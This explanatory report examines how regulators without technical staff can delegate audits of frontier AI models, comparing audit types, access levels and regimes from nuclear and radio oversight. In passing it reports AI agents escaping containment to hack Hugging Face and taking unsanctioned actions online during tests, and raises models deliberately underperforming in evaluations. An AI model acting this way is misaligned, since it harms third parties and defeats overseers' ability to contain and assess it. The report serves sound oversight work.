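# Delegating technical audits of frontier AI models: matching audit scope and regulatory powers to a regulator's expertise

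## What is a technical audit of a frontier model, and why would a regulator delegate it?

A technical audit of a frontier AI model is an outside examination of the model, or of its developer (the company that trains it), against stated criteria, and it ends in a finding that the auditor signs. Governments now regulate frontier developers, often through agencies with few or no machine-learning staff. California, New York and Illinois have all enacted oversight laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). An agency without technical staff can try to build its own laboratory, or it can require a delegated audit, in which somebody else audits the developer and the agency acts on the result. How well a delegated audit works depends on which parts of the job the agency hands over and what it can do with the findings.

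A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. That level keeps rising, so any definition needs a rule for which models qualify. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models). Legislators tend to use cruder measures, usually the computing power used in training. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US House, would cover only systems whose training cost more than $100 million in computing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, as The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports. Brundage and colleagues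 prefer to measure capability because it is closer to what people fear. But that takes expertise the agency lacks, whereas an official can find a company's revenue in its accounts.

### The risks auditors look for

Cyber risk is already concrete because models have found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities, as the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) notes. The biological risk is that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The American AI Security Act, a House bill described in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, would have the National Security Agency check models for that ability before release. Loss of control means a system acts outside the limits its operators set. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform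 for open-source AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026). OpenAI had prompted the agents to attempt advanced hacking, but only inside a test.

The Hugging Face breach began with a model that OpenAI had not released, Broadband Breakfast reports, so an audit limited to released products would not have covered that model. Brundage and colleagues want audits to include models that a company uses only internally. Their list of risks is also longer than the one in most bills and includes the theft of a model or user data, as well as harms that build up socially, such as addiction to AI.

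### Evaluations, audits and what an auditor gets to see

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. An audit may include evaluations, but the auditor must also compare the results with a legal rule or with the developer's safety framework, which is its written protocol for assessing and reducing severe risks, and sign a conclusion. Suppose a tester finds that a model completes 30 of 100 simulated break-ins (the numbers are invented). An agency can do almost nothing with that score alone. It also needs to know whether the developer promised stronger safeguards for a model this capable, whether those safeguards exist, and whether they work.

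*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024), which compares nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries, uses "audit" more broadly to include exploratory testing. The narrower sense suits a regulator better because it involves criteria that a company can breach, whereas a score alone does not establish a breach.

Stein and colleagues sort audits of AI developers by what the auditor examines:

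- A governance audit covers how the company runs itself: how it identifies risks, who is responsible for what, what it does in an emergency. The auditor mostly reads documents, and a background in compliance goes a long way.
- A security audit covers the defences, digital and physical, that keep unauthorised people away from the company's models and data. Security professionals already do similar work in other industries.
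- A model audit covers the model itself. It can be as simple as running a multiple-choice benchmark or as hard as adversarial testing, in which specialists deliberately try to make the model misbehave. Testing for biological risk takes machine-learning engineers and people who know biology.

Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing*, an early account by an organisation that tests models from outside, adds audits of training design and of deployment plans. Both additions affect when an auditor can object. An auditor who reviews a training plan can do so before a dangerous model exists, which is impossible when testing a finished model. Brundage and colleagues worry that a clean result from auditing the model alone can mislead, because risk also depends on the software around the model, the hardware it runs on and the people who make decisions about it.

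Auditors also differ in how much access they have to a model. With black-box access, the auditor sends inputs and reads outputs, as an ordinary user would. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model gives to each candidate next word. With white-box access, the auditor can examine the model's internal workings, including its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds.

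An auditor may need to see more than the model itself. In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists what they can receive under these agreements, depending on the evaluation: saved copies of models from different stages of training, source code, training data, monitoring systems, and conversations with the engineers responsible. Much of this could never go into a public report because it is commercially sensitive or would help an attacker. Brundage and colleagues give this as their main reason for thinking that published disclosures cannot replace audits.

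Access also limits how much confidence a finding deserves. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels and place the best current practice at the lowest. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and they judge that the top two levels are not yet feasible. An agency that receives a clean report today should therefore assume that the findings depend a good deal on trusting the developer's word.

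Stein and colleagues divide any audit into three steps: developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. If a developer claims that its safeguards stop users from getting help with a dangerous pathogen, developing the method means writing the test questions, deciding what counts as help and setting how many failures are too many. To collect the evidence, testers put the questions to the model, try to get past its safeguards and record the answers. Judging means deciding whether those answers amount to a failure, whether more tests are needed and what to report. Three kinds of audit with three steps each make nine jobs, and an agency could do some of them itself and delegate the rest.

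### What different regulators know

Some regulators are general law-enforcement or consumer agencies. In California, the Attorney General enforces SB 53, the state's 2025 frontier AI law, and the Office of Emergency Services receives the incident reports. An attorney general's office knows how to gather documents, question witnesses and prove in court that a company broke the law. In November 2026 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had developed and tested models without adequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. Lawyers can show that a safeguard was missing or that a company broke a promise, but they need outside technical judgement to argue that an existing safeguard was inadequate.

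A sector regulator, such as an aviation or nuclear safety authority, employs engineers and routinely carries out technical inspections. In US aviation, Stein and colleagues found public bodies heavily involved in all three audit steps. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body judges only the auditors. Some of the engineers' knowledge would carry over to AI. An aircraft inspector can probably recognise a badly documented test, but has never had to check whether an aircraft deliberately performed below its ability during one, a possibility Brundage and colleagues raise for AI models.

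The third arrangement pairs an authority that can give orders with a public technical body that can test models. Government AI institutes such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation can do the testing, but usually cannot order a developer to do anything. New York is trying to set up such a pairing. According to The Paypers, a new state office called DIGIT will oversee large developers, and a new research centre at Binghamton University will evaluate advanced systems and help DIGIT review the safety frameworks that companies submit. The law behind this arrangement takes effect in January 2027, so there has been no enforcement under it yet.

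### Relying on someone who knows more

A regulator may delegate audits because it lacks the expertise and staff to do them itself. Brundage and colleagues argue that a private auditing profession would spare the public from depending entirely on governments for expertise, staff and speed. Guidelines from the Center for Democracy and Technology, summarised in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, call for experts in fields from cybersecurity to mental health, and few agencies could employ them all.

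A California state report of November 2026 recommends a full system for delegating audits, which would need legislation. The state would set mandatory standards, and licensed private bodies would turn these into test procedures, assess the developers continuously and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Representative Josh Gottheimer, the sponsor of the American AI Security Act, objects to relying on private testers for the gravest risks. He holds that outside organisations lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace government review, MeriTalk reports.

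Delegating an audit creates what economists call a principal-agent problem. The regulator (the principal) relies on an auditor (the agent) who knows more than it does and may want something different. The regulator cannot easily tell a good auditor from a poor one before the work starts, or see how thorough the auditor is being once it is under way. Car owners have the same problem with mechanics, but they soon find out whether the brakes work. If catastrophic AI failures are rare, careless and careful audits can produce the same clean reports, possibly for years.

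Auditors do have other interests. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. When METR investigated the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI gave it free access to a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. The access METR used was worth about $400,000, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). This is evidence of dependence, but it does not show that METR softened its findings. It does show that the auditor shares the regulator's problem, because it relies for evidence on the developer, which knows more than anyone else.

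A regulator that cannot audit a frontier model itself has to rely on others whether or not it delegates. According to the Carnegie Endowment, SB 53 trusts developers to design their own risk management, because they hold much of the expertise, and gives public bodies the power to verify developers' claims. If an agency can neither verify those claims nor delegate the work, it has to trust a company that wants to release its product. Delegating lets it rely instead on an auditor with less stake in the release, which is an improvement, though a smaller one where the developer chooses the auditor.

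Auditors cannot compel anyone either, and Apollo Research accepts that their recommendations need regulatory authority behind them. People who work on audit law disagree about how legal force affects audits. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a law. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator behind the state's auditor laws, is more worried about voluntary testing staged to reassure the public, which she thinks strong legal requirements prevent. Both can be right, because organisations have less room to do the minimum when the law requires them to meet demanding criteria than when it only requires them to obtain a report.

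### From voluntary testing to legal duties, 2023–2026

Outside testing of frontier models began with the developers' consent. In July 2023, seven US companies promised the White House that independent experts would take part in testing their models before release. That November, the British and American governments announced institutes to test models. Brundage and colleagues report that the two institutes found safety problems that developers fixed before release. The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models began to apply a year later. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed one safety bill in 2024 and signed another, SB 53, in 2025. According to a California Assembly analysis, legislators had by then removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 to address opponents' concerns.

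SB 53 took effect in January 2026. In June President Trump signed an executive order that kept federal testing voluntary, while Illinois legislators passed SB 315, which requires annual third-party audits, as Edinger (2026) reported in *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*. House members introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. In September California adopted two laws on auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, and the heads of six technology companies endorsed outside auditors in a White House accord that created no legal obligation. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect in January 2027, and the Illinois audits begin in 2028, according to Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's survey of the new rules. Congress has passed nothing comparable. In early December 2026 the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found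 no clear consensus on what a federal law should contain. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that one of the FRONTIER Act's two lead sponsors was still reworking it.

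## Should a regulator without technical staff assess frontier models itself?

An agency with new powers over frontier developers but no engineers could start testing models itself and learn as it went. The main objection is that it would get answers wrong without knowing it. The arguments for doing so mostly concern assessment by public agencies in general, and only some of them hold for an agency without engineers.

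### How an unqualified agency goes wrong

Regulators usually know less than the companies they regulate. Howell (2024), in *Who Will Monitor the AI Monitors?*, thinks AI makes this worse because developers themselves are still finding out what their models can do. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, also warn that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly and escape detection. This partly helps the regulator, since a company surprised by its own model has less of an advantage over an outside tester. But the company still has the computing power and staff to investigate the surprise. Hatheway (2026) reports in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector.

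Technical staff are expensive and take a long time to hire. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) advertised one research post in *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*, which lists six stages of selection plus security vetting. One stage is a technical interview with an expert already on the institute's staff, and an agency with no engineers has nobody to conduct such an interview. Applications closed on 6 September 2026, and sixteen days later Anthropic and OpenAI launched three new models between them, as ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reported.

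If an agency without technical staff tests a model itself, it can easily misread the result. An official might ask the model for help with a dangerous pathogen and record a pass when it refuses. A specialist would have reworded the request, or spread it over many innocent-looking questions, and might have got the help. The official could just as easily block a release because the model explained some virology, not knowing that the same explanation appears in undergraduate textbooks. AISI advertises for people who can choose the right baseline for an experiment and notice when somebody has read too much or too little into a result.

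Suppose that 10 of 100 new models are dangerous, and that an unskilled tester catches 6 of them but wrongly flags 18 of the 90 safe ones. The agency then blocks 24 models, three-quarters of them safe, and lets 4 dangerous ones out. Companies will use their lawyers to contest the 18 wrong blocks at once, but the agency may hear nothing about the 4 dangerous models until one of them does harm. An agency that learns mainly from complaints will probably loosen its test and so miss more dangerous models.

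### What public assessment has going for it

The most obvious advantage of public testing is its funding. Taxes pay for AISI, which has no commercial conflicts of interest, as Mint's opinion column *AI oversight* points out, whereas METR has relied on free model access from OpenAI. But public funding removes only one source of pressure. Hatheway objected to a White House proposal for a working group of officials and industry executives to design government model reviews, and noted that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation describes itself as industry's "primary point of contact" in government. Ministers who want AI companies to invest in their country also have a reason to go easy on them. And a public tester without legal powers has to stay on good terms with developers because, like METR, it needs their models.

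Public bodies can also use secret information. Testers can better judge whether a model would help an attacker if they know what attackers are currently trying, and much of that is classified. AISI's chemical and biological team plans to work more closely with the security services, and applicants must be eligible for Developed Vetting, a check that typically requires about ten years' residence in the UK. Gottheimer prefers government review to private testers partly because of clearances of this kind. But a government body needs cleared specialists to have this advantage. A consumer agency would first have to get its officials cleared, and they would also need the expertise to understand the classified material.

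Another argument for the regulator assessing models itself is public accountability. The House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) concludes that decisions about which risks society should accept must rest with a government accountable to Parliament. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* summarises evidence to the committee that each company currently applies its own safety threshold and judges whether it has met it. This is a good reason for public officials to set the threshold, but a much weaker reason for them to run the tests, because a minister can decide how much risk is too much and leave the measuring to someone else.

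Probably the best of the four arguments is that a regulator learns by doing audits itself. Stein and colleagues recommend that government institutes audit advanced models partly to build up their own expertise, since the science of evaluation is so young. Delegation can prevent this learning. If contractors write the tests, run them and send over a short report of their conclusions, they will learn a great deal, but the agency's staff may know little more after the fifth audit than before the first, which would make them steadily less able to question the contractors they depend on.

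Still, practice mostly teaches people who have enough background to see why a test failed. A lawyer who runs an automated benchmark learns little beyond how to run it. So the argument supports hiring a few engineers and giving them models to test, but not giving their first results legal force, because they can learn just as much when no company's release depends on the outcome.

### Wills's case for supervision

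In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills proposes that governments supervise AI companies much as they supervise banks. A law would forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submitted to supervision. Public servants would then receive regular reports on the developer's activities, safety measures and test results. Without opening a formal investigation, they could request more information, read internal documents, sit in on meetings and interview employees at any level. This access would also let them see undisclosed models that a company uses internally.

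The other half of the proposal is to let supervisors decide when and how forcefully to intervene. They might start with informal advice and go as far as delaying a release or, in extreme cases, revoking a licence. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Wills as suggesting powers to "prohibit, delay, order modifications to, or undo" a deployment. The post argues that without some threat of punishment, supervisors would be "mere well-informed spectators to a catastrophic failure".

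Wills favours this approach because many of the risks, including the most serious, are still speculative, and rigid rules written today would soon be out of date. Supervisors could begin by monitoring developers and passing good safety practices between them, then supervise more strictly if they found something alarming. He thinks the approach suits fields where the regulator is uncertain and needs the chance to build expertise, so it seems well suited to an agency that has none.

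Lawyers could use much of the information power effectively. They could demand a developer's internal test reports, or interview an engineer who objected to a launch. They could compare two companies' reports and ask why only one company tests its models before using them internally. But they would struggle to spot omissions, because a developer can answer every question truthfully and never mention a worrying test if nobody asking the questions knows that such a test exists.

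Discretion is much harder to exercise without expertise. Suppose an engineer tells interviewers that the safeguards are weak and a manager says they are fine. Supervisors who can't follow the technical dispute will either believe whoever explains it better, which will often be the company, or act on a hunch. Wills warns that supervisors can become too deferential, especially where industry pays much more than government, and that they can use their powers arbitrarily or too vigorously. He proposes hiring people with enough technical expertise to engage with developers, and attracting them with public service and real decision-making power where the salary falls short. He therefore assumes that the agency will not stay without engineers for long.

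He makes the same assumption when he cites aviation, nuclear power, food and drug safety, and environmental protection as fields where officials supervise companies that know more than they do. The aviation and nuclear authorities have their own engineers, who can challenge a test report. These precedents show that a regulator can supervise companies despite knowing less, but they offer little reassurance for an agency where nobody could identify what it doesn't know.

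*Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, the article that Wills was summarising, sets three conditions for using supervision at all:

- no other kind of regulation could meet the objective;
- the objective matters more than the risks of giving public servants discretion;
- supervision could actually achieve the objective.

An agency with no engineers fails the last of these when it must decide whether a safeguard is good enough. It may pass when it must decide whether a company hid an incident or skipped a promised step. The proposal can be fixed, though, because little in it requires supervisors to run tests themselves. They could order a test, have someone else run it, and then use their discretion on the result. They would need at least one or two people who can read the result critically, which is far less demanding than having a laboratory.

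### The UK AI Security Institute

AISI, a directorate of the British science and technology department, is the best evidence that a public body can assess frontier models. Mint reports that it has more than 100 technical staff, drawn from AI companies, universities and safety organisations, and an annual budget of about £66 million, and that the government gave it £240 million in 2025. In October 2026 the government promised a further £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

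To recruit these people, the government had to go outside its usual pay framework for digital and technology jobs. Most offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000, according to the AI Security Institute's (AISI) advertisement. At the top grade, the base salary is £74,605 and a technical allowance adds £70,395. An agency limited to the base salary would be offering senior researchers about half of what AISI pays. Many of AISI's staff still took a pay cut to join, which partly supports Wills's hope that public service will attract talent. However, AISI attracted them with substantial extra pay rather than the decision-making power he thought would help.

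In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) judge the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) highly effective. They credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release and building Inspect, a free software framework for running evaluations that several other national institutes and independent evaluators now use. The number of vulnerabilities found doesn't show how serious they were or how many AISI missed, but this record is still strong evidence that public employees can do this work.

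A 2026 evaluation by the AI Security Institute (AISI) gives a better idea of what such a body can tell a government. AISI measured how many months the hacking abilities of leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lagged behind those of closed models, which stay under the developer's control. It found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as frontier closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

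If a closed model turns out to be dangerously good at hacking, officials may have about half a year to prepare before anyone can download a similar model, which nobody could then reliably recall. Estimating this gap requires comparable results for models from several companies over more than a year, so an audit of a single developer would not have been enough. The estimate covers only cyber abilities, and the gap for biological risks could be quite different.

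AISI has technical expertise but cannot make a company hand over a model. In September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it first, although the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Later that month, according to ITPro, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say access returned after 17 days. British ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access, and by October the institute was testing the newest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

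AISI can advise the government. In November 2026 it wrote to the prime minister that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. If AISI, with more than 100 specialists and early access to the models, can't vouch for the safeguards on the next generation, a regulator without technical staff shouldn't try to, and it should be suspicious of any auditor who offers to.

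The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants a new regulator, separate from AISI, with powers to require independent checks of safety claims, pause risky training and stop a release. According to the Society for Computers & Law, ministers would set the limits on risk, AISI would supply technical evidence, and the new body would enforce the rules. Wills, by contrast, would give the same supervisors both the information and the discretion. Splitting the roles lets a new regulator start work sooner because the testers already exist, but its officials will still have to understand AISI's evidence, including how uncertain it is.

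In August 2026, AISI disclosed that agents it was testing had taken unsanctioned actions on the live internet. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models have also been involved in security incidents during testing. To find out whether an agent can break into computer systems, a tester has to give it tools, a target and time to work. The tester also has to keep it from reaching anything else, monitor it and be ready to stop it. Even companies that build these agents, and a government institute that specialises in testing them, have had trouble containing them. An agency with no engineers should not run such tests, because it could cause the harm it was set up to prevent. Multiple-choice tests are different because the model only has to produce answers.

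### Assess anyway, delegate or borrow

An agency with no engineers can assess models anyway, delegate the work to private bodies, or borrow the staff of a public institute.

The agency can reasonably assess models itself where a mistake would do little harm. It could hire two or three engineers to run simple tests on open-weight models, which it can do without a developer's permission. An institute or a university could help interview the first recruits. Stein and colleagues advise auditors to develop their tests on open models before applying them to closed ones. According to AISI's figures, the engineers would be practising on models about as good at hacking as the closed frontier was half a year earlier. The agency can't defend clearing or blocking a frontier model based on such tests.

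Whether the regulator should ever grow into a full testing body depends mostly on the size of its jurisdiction. Stein and colleagues estimate that auditing could take hundreds of public employees in a jurisdiction as large as the EU or the US, though they call this a rough first approximation. AISI does useful work with fewer, but it has no law to enforce. A small country or a single American state that built a similar body would be competing with AISI, the developers and other employers for the same few specialists.

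Delegating to private bodies is easier to defend for audits of a company's governance and security, where established professions already do similar work, than for tests that depend on classified information. Stein and colleagues' decision scheme would likewise keep the most safety-critical model tests with public bodies. Delegation also requires suitable auditors, and a new agency should check that they exist before its law makes their reports compulsory. The agency then has to make the developer give the auditor access. It also needs to receive the evidence along with the auditor's conclusions so that it can question them. An agency that seconds one of its own engineers to each audit would gain some of the experience it otherwise misses by delegating.

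Borrowing testers from a public institute is the newest of these options, and it looks like the best one for biological and cyber risks, provided an institute will take on the work. It combines the institute's testers with the regulator's legal powers, much as New York plans to do within one state. Borrowing across borders is even newer. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he was opening up AISI's capabilities and expertise to other countries, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

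Australia could be an early user of the international network of AI safety institutes. In November its government proposed a new AI safety regulator to enforce mandatory standards, including independent evaluation of frontier models. Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026) explains that a parliamentary committee has since suggested letting companies that train models abroad meet the requirements through the network. The committee envisions evaluators working inside the companies with "employee-like access". None of this is law yet, but if it were enacted, Australia would not have to send its own testers to those companies.

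A regulator that relies on a foreign institute such as AISI takes on some of that institute's problems. AISI serves the British government first, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri already warn it against overstretching its technical staff, so a foreign regulator may have to wait when the institute is busy. The institute's priorities may also not match the regulator's statute. An agency responsible for chatbots' effects on children would get limited help from virologists. Developers now give the institute access voluntarily, and they may become more guarded once they know that its findings can lead to a fine in another country. This last concern is a guess, since nobody has tried such an arrangement.

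Access is the most serious weakness. A regulator that relied on AISI alone in September 2026 could have gone 17 days without anyone to test new American models, because of a decision that neither it nor AISI had any say in. The US government can also do more than ask for a delay. Its intervention in June took two leading models offline worldwide for 18 days, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). A borrowing agency would therefore be wise to have agreements with more than one institute, including at least one American institute for as long as most of the leading Western developers are American. It also needs a legal right of access that does not depend on any institute's good relations with a developer. Its own legislature has to grant that right, because no British agreement can.

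## Which parts of an audit can be delegated, and which need a public body?

An agency with no engineers can reasonably let a private firm check whether a developer keeps proper records, but letting the same firm probe a model for knowledge of biological weapons is a much bigger decision. Stein and colleagues used nine existing audit regimes to develop a method for distinguishing such cases. They would leave governance, most security work and simple model tests to private auditors under public oversight, and have public bodies take part directly in deep model tests for critical risks. This is a problem for an agency without engineers, because it is least able to run those deep tests.

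### Nine regimes and seven factors

Stein and colleagues chose nine audit regimes from critical infrastructure sectors, favouring those with rapid innovation. Eight are American: civil aircraft, medical software, radio-frequency devices, company accounts, credit ratings, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, on the power grid and at defence contractors. The ninth covers large online platforms in the EU. For each regime they recorded who develops the audit, who collects the evidence and who judges it. Public bodies take part in all three steps for nuclear cybersecurity, aircraft, medical software and online platforms, and in two steps for defence contractors. In the other four regimes, public bodies mostly only help set the rules.

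To explain the differences, Stein and colleagues rated every regime high, medium or low on seven factors. Criticality combines the first four in the table below: possible harm to outsiders, uncertainty about the risk, the cost of verification and the sensitivity of the information. Most of the factors are hard to measure, so they used proxies. They measured market concentration with the Herfindahl index, which adds up the squares of firms' market shares and is therefore high when a few firms dominate. The table gives each proxy, with the ratings for a regime that relies heavily on public auditors and one that relies on private ones.

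| Factor | Proxy | Nuclear cybersecurity | Radio devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible harm to outsiders | Impact and likelihood of a related event in the UK's National Risk Register | High | Low |
| Uncertainty about risk | Length of the relevant ISO (international) standards, and the share still in draft | Medium | Low |
| Cost of verification | How invasive the audit procedure is | Medium | Medium |
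| Sensitivity of information | Strictest official limits on who may see product information | High | High |
| Market concentration | Herfindahl index | High | Low |
| Rarity of skills | Typical salary for the work | Medium | Low |
| Public attention | Google News results, 2019–2024 | High | Low |

They then counted high as 3, medium as 2 and low as 1, and averaged the ratings for each regime. Nuclear cybersecurity scored highest at 2.66, followed by aircraft at 2.43 and medical software at 2.29, while radio devices and company accounts tied for lowest at 1.43. Public bodies tend to do most of the auditing in the high-scoring regimes. Stein and colleagues think criticality and market concentration matter most. Criticality matters because a lenient auditor does more damage where failures are catastrophic and hard to detect, which makes independence more important. Concentration matters because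 a slow public body can handle a few companies but not thousands.

### Nuclear plants and radios

Inspectors from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lead every cybersecurity inspection at nuclear plants, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Cybersecurity Inspection Program* (2026). Months before an inspection, the team asks the plant for documents and chooses which systems to sample. Two qualified inspectors then spend about a week on site, walking through the facility and interviewing staff. Contractors accompany them as technical experts but may not speak for the NRC. Afterwards, colleagues from headquarters and the other regions discuss the findings, and the inspecting region may revise its view of how serious they are.

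Even this regime delegates a good deal. Of the 55 operating plants, 54 based their cybersecurity plans on a template from the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, after the NRC reviewed and accepted it. The industry therefore did much of the work of developing the standard. Contractors supply some of the expertise for collecting evidence, but the NRC is still responsible for the inspection and the finding.

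The American telecoms regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), has radio devices approved through a mostly private system, which its *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies* (2026) sets out. An accredited laboratory measures a device's emissions, and one of 39 certification bodies reviews the results and decides whether to approve the device. The certification bodies send the FCC the evidence behind each approval and later test samples of the products they have approved. If a device falls into a category on an FCC list, the certification body must ask the FCC for guidance before approving it.

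Stein and colleagues explain the contrast partly by saying that radio audits involve less sensitive information and easier verification, but in their appendix they rate the two regimes the same on both counts. They also appear to rate radio devices too low on two other factors. They count about 5,000 pages of relevant radio standards, although "low" means fewer than 2,000 on their scale, and they report a Herfindahl score of 557, although "medium" starts at 500. Correcting both ratings raises the radio average from 1.43 to 1.71, which is still far below the nuclear score, but the two regimes then differ on only one part of criticality, possible harm.

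If the possible harm mostly determines which parts of an audit can be delegated, an agency without engineers can start by asking what would happen if the auditor were wrong. Officials need much less technical knowledge to answer that than to run the audit.

The FCC has also found that relying on private bodies can cause problems when sensitive information is involved. Accreditors check whether a laboratory is competent, but they do not consider national security. In 2025 the FCC barred laboratories and certification bodies that foreign adversaries own or control, and by April 2026 it had withdrawn or refused recognition to 23 laboratories, according to an FCC statement (2026). The FCC kept the testing private but limited who could do it, and an AI regulator could do the same.

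### From the cases to an allocation

Stein and colleagues compare four types of auditor. Public bodies have legal mandates, security clearances and no need for repeat business, but they are slow to expand. Private experts appointed by a public body bring specialist skills and can be fairly independent, but appointing them takes time and some may also sell consulting to the company they audit. Auditors chosen by the developer can expand quickly but have a reason to be lenient if they want to be hired again. Internal auditors know the product best but share their employer's interests.

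The three-step logic matches audits to these types of auditor. The first step is to judge how critical the audit is. A critical audit should go to a public body or to experts it appoints, and auditors selected by the developer are acceptable only where the risks are well understood and the test is standardised. The second step is to judge who can do the audit efficiently, either because they already have the staff, skills and access or because they could build them at reasonable cost. A large number of audits favours private firms, if the audits don't require sensitive information. The third step is to pick the type of auditor whose strengths fit the results of the first two. For nuclear cybersecurity, the first step settles the choice. Radio devices go on to the second step, where the number of products makes private testing the practical choice.

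Applied to frontier AI, the logic gives roughly this allocation:

| Audit | Developing the method | Collecting evidence | Judging evidence | Access for collecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | All types of auditor | Private auditors | Private auditors, under public oversight | Documents and staff; no model access |
| Security | All types of auditor | Private auditors, except on the most sensitive systems | Private auditors, under public oversight, with the same exception | Premises and security systems |
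| Benchmarks | All types of auditor | Private auditors | Private auditors, under public oversight | Black-box |
| Adversarial tests for critical risks | All types of auditor | Public body or experts it appoints | Public body or experts it appoints | Grey-box or white-box |

Developers may help to collect evidence for any of these. Auditors who are only developing a method can often work with similar data or a similar model, and those judging the evidence can usually rely on reports, with further access if something looks wrong. Studies of a model's wider effects on society may need anonymised records of how people use it. (One heading in the paper assigns "Gray- and Black-Box" tests to public bodies. It must be a slip, because the text below it says white-box or grey-box.)

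Stein and colleagues recommend direct public involvement for model audits that concern critical risks, need grey-box or white-box access and involve sensitive information. This leaves out dangerous tests that need only black-box access, with no view of the model's internals. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classifies querying a "helpful-only" model, a version that does not refuse requests, as black-box access. A private tester with such a model could ask how to make a pathogen and perhaps get a usable answer. It would be safer to decide who runs a test based on the risk and the sensitivity of the results, and to decide the level of access separately.

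### Two audits of one developer

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that is unusually good at biology. The regulator wants a review of the developer's risk-management records and a white-box test of whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

When auditing the records, the auditor checks that the company has listed its risks, estimated how likely and how severe they are, assigned safeguards to them and written an emergency procedure. The underlying risk may be catastrophic, but the first step does not call for a public body because this check is cheap, its methods are familiar from other industries, and most of the documents would do the public little harm if they leaked. At the second step, many compliance auditors already have the skills, which points to a private firm under public oversight.

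The auditing firm doesn't need access to the model, but it does need the original records and interviews with the people who keep them, because a summary prepared for the auditor could omit information that reflects badly on the company. Eleven practitioners whom Stein and colleagues consulted in 2024 estimated that documenting and checking a risk-management system would take one or two people up to four weeks.

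The weapons test scores high on every part of criticality. The possible harm is enormous, nobody can estimate it well, the methods are not standardised, and a detailed record of what worked would be useful to a terrorist. The test therefore needs a public body or experts it appoints. The same practitioners estimated that a test of this kind would take 10 to 100 people one month.

Charnock and colleagues divide the access such a team needs into three parts, beginning with access to the model. White-box testers can read its activations (the numbers it computes while processing a prompt) and its gradients (which show how changes inside the model would alter its output). They can also fine-tune it (train it a little further), which is valuable in a weapons test because a model that refuses to answer may still have the knowledge, and fine-tuning may bring it out.

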